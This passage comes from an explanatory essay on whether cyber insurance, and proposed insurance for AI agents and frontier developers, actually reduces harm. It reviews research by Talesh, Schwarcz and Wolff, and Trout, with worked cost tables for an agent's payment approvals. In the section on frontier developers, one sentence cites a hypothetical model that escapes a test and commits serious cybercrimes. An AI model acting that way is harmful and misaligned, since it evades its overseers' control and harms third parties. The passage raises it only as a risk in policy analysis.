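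The sizes of these ratios are less reliable than they look. Since 96% of companies had hardening software, the ratio of 5.58 depends on the few that did not. Suppose that, out of 1,000 companies, 8 of the 40 without the software had an incident. If only 5 of the 40 had had one, the ratio would have been about 3.5.

Companies with a control may also differ from the others in ways that matter more than the control. Fixing high-severity flaws within a week had a higher ratio than fixing critical flaws as quickly, although critical flaws are more dangerous. A company that fixes even the less serious flaws within a week is probably careful in other ways too.

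The results for multi-factor authentication show the same problem. Companies that required it for remote logins, administrators' accounts and sensitive data had a ratio of 1.44, or about 31% fewer incidents. But when the analysts looked only at the question about administrators' accounts, the ratio was 0.85, meaning that companies that required it there were about 18% more likely to have an incident. Requiring a second proof of identity is unlikely to have caused more incidents. The result could be due to chance, or the companies that used the control may already have been more attractive targets.

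The study also counted incidents rather than the money lost, and included notices that never led to an insured loss. It examined each control separately, so multiplying the ratios does not give the controls' combined effect. Multiplying the top three would imply that together they prevent 97% of incidents, which is not credible.

The company's later research found smaller differences, though it addressed different questions. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that companies with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication were 9% less likely to have a breach than those with other kinds. Hardening still ranked among the most effective controls, which is some reason to trust the earlier ranking more than the exact ratios.

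Independent researchers cannot easily check any of this because the claims data is proprietary. Woods and Wolff describe scientific studies of cyber risk as underdeveloped. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, even insurers' own records often don't show which safeguards a company had when an incident occurred, because the lawyers overseeing the investigation may not want that information recorded.

### Do insurers change what companies do?

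*Insuring Cyberinsecurity*, a 2025 book by law professor Talesh, is the most thorough study of how cyber insurers influence security. Between 2016 and 2022, Talesh interviewed 70 people in the industry, attended eight conferences, and analyzed policies, applications and other documents. Talesh concludes that insurers' efforts to improve security are "largely symbolic", meaning that they make insurers and their customers look responsible but do little to prevent breaches.

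Many policies came with free scans, employee training, document templates and a few hours of consulting. Some interviewees said that fewer than 10% of buyers used these services, though this was an impression, not a count. The reasons people gave are plausible. Some buyers feared that the insurer would use what it learned to reject a claim, and others thought the services were poor. One security expert pointed out that an insurer can't include $120,000 of security in a policy with a $20,000 premium.

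Better security did not reliably lower the premium, either. A former chief information security officer told Talesh about correcting a company's application at renewal. The previous year, someone had answered "yes" to questions about security plans and risk assessments without knowing whether the answers were true. The officer changed several to "no" and warned the finance chief that the premium might rise. The insurer renewed the policy at a lower price and never asked why the answers had changed.

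Companies did use the lawyers and investigators their insurers offered after a breach, when they needed help urgently, but that help came too late to prevent the breach.

Many of the interviews Talesh quotes took place in 2019, when insurers were competing for customers by asking less of them. Within two years, ransomware had led insurers to make some security controls a condition of cover. The interviews are therefore good evidence that free services and vague incentives did little to improve security, but weaker evidence about what happens when an insurer refuses to cover a company that doesn't use multi-factor authentication.

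In the Sophos and Marsh surveys described earlier, many companies said that insurers' demands had affected their security. But companies also had their own reasons to fear ransomware, which was in the news, so they cannot know which controls they would have bought if no insurer had asked.

Research on car insurance shows how to separate an insurer's influence from the habits customers already had. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a study of US drivers by Jin and Vasserman. Drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were safer than average to begin with, and they became 30% safer once monitoring started. A cyber insurer could run a similar test by introducing a new requirement for half of its customers a year before the other half, then comparing the two groups' incidents.

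### Do total losses fall?

Even if insurers make their customers safer, criminals can attack someone else. Suppose a new security control reduces successful attacks on an insurer's customers from ten a year to seven, and the criminals attack three uninsured companies instead. The insurer receives 30% fewer claims, but the number of victims stays the same. Insurance can also make crime more profitable if it helps victims pay larger ransoms.

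Insurers can also save money without preventing harm. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 Ponemon Institute study in which a breached company's legal costs averaged $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying people. An insurer could therefore save more by hiring a good lawyer early than by preventing a few breaches. When those lawyers limit what investigators write down, they make the next attack harder to prevent.

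Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurance helps companies pay for incidents and avoid liability but does little to strengthen security. That conclusion seems too harsh for the years since 2020, when insurers at least helped spread a few basic security controls. But nobody has shown that cyber insurance reduced society's total losses, which was the point of the 2012 workshop. In 2022, the US passed a law that would have the government collect reports of cyber incidents itself.

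### Why AI insurance might not make AI safer

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat this history. They argue first that insurers lack data because many AI incidents stay hidden. An insurer that learns only about the most visible failures may guard against the wrong ones.

Insurers could make up for this by inspecting each customer's systems, but most lack the staff. As in cyber insurance, an insurer that insists on a thorough inspection may also lose the sale.

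An insurer that can't tell a safe agent from an unsafe one has to base its price on something easier to measure, usually the customer's revenue and industry, so a company that makes its agent safer still pays the same premium. Suppose the scheduling company expects its payment agent's mistakes to cost $15,000 a year, and its insurance would pay 80% of that. Having an employee approve the larger payments would cost $9,000 a year and reduce the expected loss to $3,000.

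| Insurance | Yearly savings from the approval step | Worth $9,000? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12,000 | Yes |
| Same premium with or without the step | $2,400 | No |
| Premium falls by the amount the insurer saves | $12,000 | Yes |

With a flat premium, the company has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance. An insurer can remove this moral hazard only if it knows whether the employee actually checks the payments.

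An insurer could instead refuse to cover companies without certain safeguards, but Schwarcz and Wolff say there is little agreement on which safeguards work for AI. They cite a 2025 IBM study in which 97% of companies that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper access controls for their AI. That figure alone doesn't show whether access controls help, because companies without a breach may have lacked them just as often.

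If insurers exclude failures of a shared AI model or sell only small policies for them, they have less reason to help prevent the failures that could do the most damage.

Schwarcz and Wolff do not apply this argument to all AI. They think insurers may be able to predict self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide, and they accept that narrow guarantees of a model's performance can work. Their argument is therefore more convincing for agents with broad access and changing tasks than for agents that only pay approved invoices.

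Schwarcz and Wolff recommend that governments require companies to report AI incidents and to audit and test their systems. They acknowledge that regulators, like insurers, would struggle to decide which safeguards to require. But regulators could at least compel companies to share information that an insurer can only request.

### The reply from a researcher at an AI insurer

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), a post republished by the Institute for Law & AI, responds to Schwarcz and Wolff. Trout agrees that insurance may fail to reduce harm but thinks good policy could prevent this. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from a larger insurance market, but did the underlying research before joining and without AIUC's funding.

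A lack of past insurance claims arguably matters less for AI than for earlier technologies, because testers can attack an AI system thousands of times at little cost, while nobody could repeatedly make a nuclear power plant fail to see what would happen. This testing helps with common mistakes, but less with rare failures or those that appear only when many agents interact.

Trout also thinks Schwarcz and Wolff underestimate how much cyber insurers have improved. Many insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously, and insurers broadly agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection. This suggests they can identify safeguards that stay useful for years, even as attackers change their methods. An insurer that cannot calculate the right discount for a safeguard can still make it a condition of cover. In the earlier example, the scheduling company would probably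 add the $9,000 approval step if it could not get a policy otherwise.

Trout replies that even crude pricing can reduce harm. If a premium rises with how much a company uses AI, the company has a reason to use less of it where the benefits are small, even if the insurer ignores the company's safeguards. But this works only if the insurer measures the activity that creates the risk. If the scheduling company let its agent pay ten times as many invoices, a premium based on the value of the agent's payments would rise, but one based on the company's revenue would not.

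Trout argues that crude prices are at least accurate overall, citing US cyber insurers' loss ratio of only 32.4% in 2017, the year of NotPetya. This is a weak test because most insured losses from NotPetya were claimed on property policies, not cyber policies. Trout attributes the surge in claims in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, when criminals exploited the sudden move to remote work. The pandemic was probably part of the cause, but loss ratios at many large cyber insurers had already risen in 2019.

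Trout also gives older examples of insurers improving safety. US car insurers funded the development of crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. After states made employers clearly responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machinery, medicine and labor laws also changed in those years, so the decline can't all be attributed to insurers. But the example suggests that insurers put more effort into safety when policyholders can't easily dispute liability.

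### When insurance can reduce harm

Trout's longer paper, from December 2025, tries to explain why insurance reduces harm in some industries and increases it in others. Insurance has what Trout calls a "net regulatory effect" when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that comes from being insured.

Requiring insurance can make companies safer only if they would otherwise take too little care. They might do so because they could never pay for the damage from a disaster, because competitors are pushing them to hurry, or because their managers are overconfident.

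Whether insurance reduces harm also depends on the insurer, the liability rules and the type of loss. Insurers put more effort into preventing losses when they have a few large customers with high limits, because inspecting a thousand small companies costs too much. They prevent losses better when they specialize in one industry, and especially when they are mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders. Strict liability helps because it gives lawyers less room to reduce payouts without reducing harm. Losses caused by criminals and injuries that take decades to appear are harder to prevent.

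The table applies the main conditions to two groups that face very different risks.

| Condition | Companies that use or sell agents | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| They would otherwise take too little care | Partly | Probably, for disasters |
| It is clear who must pay for harm | Often, if a contract covers it | Often not |
| The insurer has a few large customers | No | Yes |
| The insurer specializes or is a mutual | A few startups specialize | No known specialist insurer or mutual |
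| The insurer can't afford to wait for claims | Usually not | Yes, if it covers disasters |

Companies that use agents already have good reasons to prevent many of their agents' mistakes. The scheduling company loses its own money if its agent pays the wrong firm. If it sells the agent to the hospital group and the agent fails, it could lose its largest customer. Trout calls the second kind of failure a "product accident" and finds that insurance can do little to improve safety there, because customers can punish a careless seller themselves.

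An important exception is when customers cannot judge a product's safety themselves. An insurer can credibly vouch for an agent if it would lose money should the agent prove unsafe. AIUC is in this business, which could help careful vendors win customers from careless ones. But the insurer must test the agent thoroughly and bear enough of the loss itself, and the previous sections gave reasons to doubt that this always happens.

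Many agent losses, such as a misdirected invoice, are also small enough for an insurer to sell policies first and learn from the claims later. But insuring small losses may not make companies safer. Trout cites research in which insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seemed to make companies more careless, while insurance against large spills and leaks seemed to reduce harm.

Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are more promising candidates, according to Trout, because their incentives are worse. They are competing for a huge market. Each pays for its own safety research, while its competitors share the benefits. And a disaster at one could damage them all, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged the nuclear industry.

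The victims of a disaster may also have no business relationship with the developer, so they can't punish it by buying elsewhere. Trout's paper gives the hypothetical example of a model that escapes from a test and commits serious cybercrimes. The intrusion at Hugging Face was a much milder case.

Developers meet the other conditions less well. Insurers would have a strong reason to prevent a disaster that they had to pay for, but they can avoid paying by excluding it. CSIS describes insurers as regulating AI "by withdrawal", without setting standards for its safe use. It is also unclear who would be responsible for many AI disasters. In comments to a California policy group, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance without liability probably won't make companies pay for the harm they cause.

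Trout therefore recommends that governments require a few frontier developers to hold at least about $2 billion of cover for specified disasters. Insurers could not exclude those disasters, and developers could not insure themselves through captives. After talking with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a policy of a few hundred million dollars, so $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. They would probably refuse to sell much more than $500 million. To provide the rest of the $2 billion, developers could form a mutual, or the government could make insurers share the risk.

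A mutual insurer owned by five developers would not spread the risk very far, since a $2 billion loss would cost them an average of $400 million each. Its main benefit would be giving each developer a financial reason to check the others' safety. Unlike most insurers, the developers would know what to look for, but they would also all want safety rules that are cheap to follow. Trout warns that where companies are liable only for falling below industry standards, a single insurer might even resist higher standards, because raising them would make its customers liable more often.

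Nuclear power is the main precedent. One US insurer employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what the engineers find. Serious incidents have become more than ten times rarer, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. But the government also regulates and inspects nuclear plants, so it is hard to know how many accidents the insurers prevented. Insurers of frontier AI developers would have no comparable regulator to share the work.

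### What a customer's insurance requirement adds

When a customer requires insurance, some suppliers have to deal with an insurer for the first time. This could improve safety, especially if a large loss would bankrupt the supplier before it paid in full. Such a supplier might otherwise ignore the risk, but with insurance it has to pay a premium every year. It also has to answer the insurer's questions, and may be asked for the first time how much its agent can spend without approval.

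But the customer usually sees only a certificate, which looks much the same whether the insurer tested the agent for a month or sent a ten-question form, so the supplier can choose the cheapest policy that satisfies the contract. Whether this leads to safer agents depends on the cost of checking them. The table continues the example of the $9,000 approval step and assumes that the careful insurer passes on all its savings.

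| Yearly cost to the supplier | Insurer with a short form | Insurer that requires approval |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | $20,000 | $10,400 |
| Approval step | $0 | $9,000 |
| Losses the supplier pays itself | $3,000 | $600 |
| Total | $23,000 | $20,000 |

The careful insurer is cheaper by $3,000, so competition should favor it. But if it must spend $5,000 a year confirming that someone really approves the payments, and adds that to the premium, its price rises to $25,000. The supplier will then choose the insurer with the short form, and the hospital group will receive a certificate for an agent with five times the expected losses.

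For a supplier ten times as large, a more thorough check costing $20,000 would still be worthwhile, because the total would be $220,000 with it and $230,000 without it. A contract requirement is therefore more likely to improve safety at large suppliers, or where automated tests make checking cheap. Small suppliers tend to get the least scrutiny. In cyber insurance, Talesh found that large companies sometimes had detailed discussions with an insurer's technical experts, while small ones often got a quote based on a form and an outside scan.

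Competition can also discourage insurers from investing in their customers' safety. If an insurer spends $5,000 helping the scheduling company fix its agent, a rival that spent nothing can offer the now safer company a lower price at renewal. A contract requirement keeps the company from dropping its insurance once the agent is safer, but the company can still switch insurers.

Trout expects a badly designed legal mandate to do little or nothing for overall welfare. Such a mandate applies to many companies, requires fairly low limits, allows many exclusions and accepts almost any insurer. The usual contract clause closely resembles it. Trout works at AIUC, which would probably benefit from broad demand for ordinary AI policies, so this conclusion is more credible for going against the company's interest. A customer's contract could do slightly better than such a law, because the customer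 can tailor it to the supplier.

No study seems to have compared suppliers whose customers require insurance with similar suppliers whose customers do not. Without that evidence, a customer that wants a safer agent has good reason to ask for safeguards directly. The hospital group could require a person to approve every payment above $5,000, ask for records of rejected payments, and reserve the right to test the agent after major changes. These terms would apply whichever insurer the scheduling company chose. The group could still require insurance to help pay for mistakes the safeguards don't prevent.
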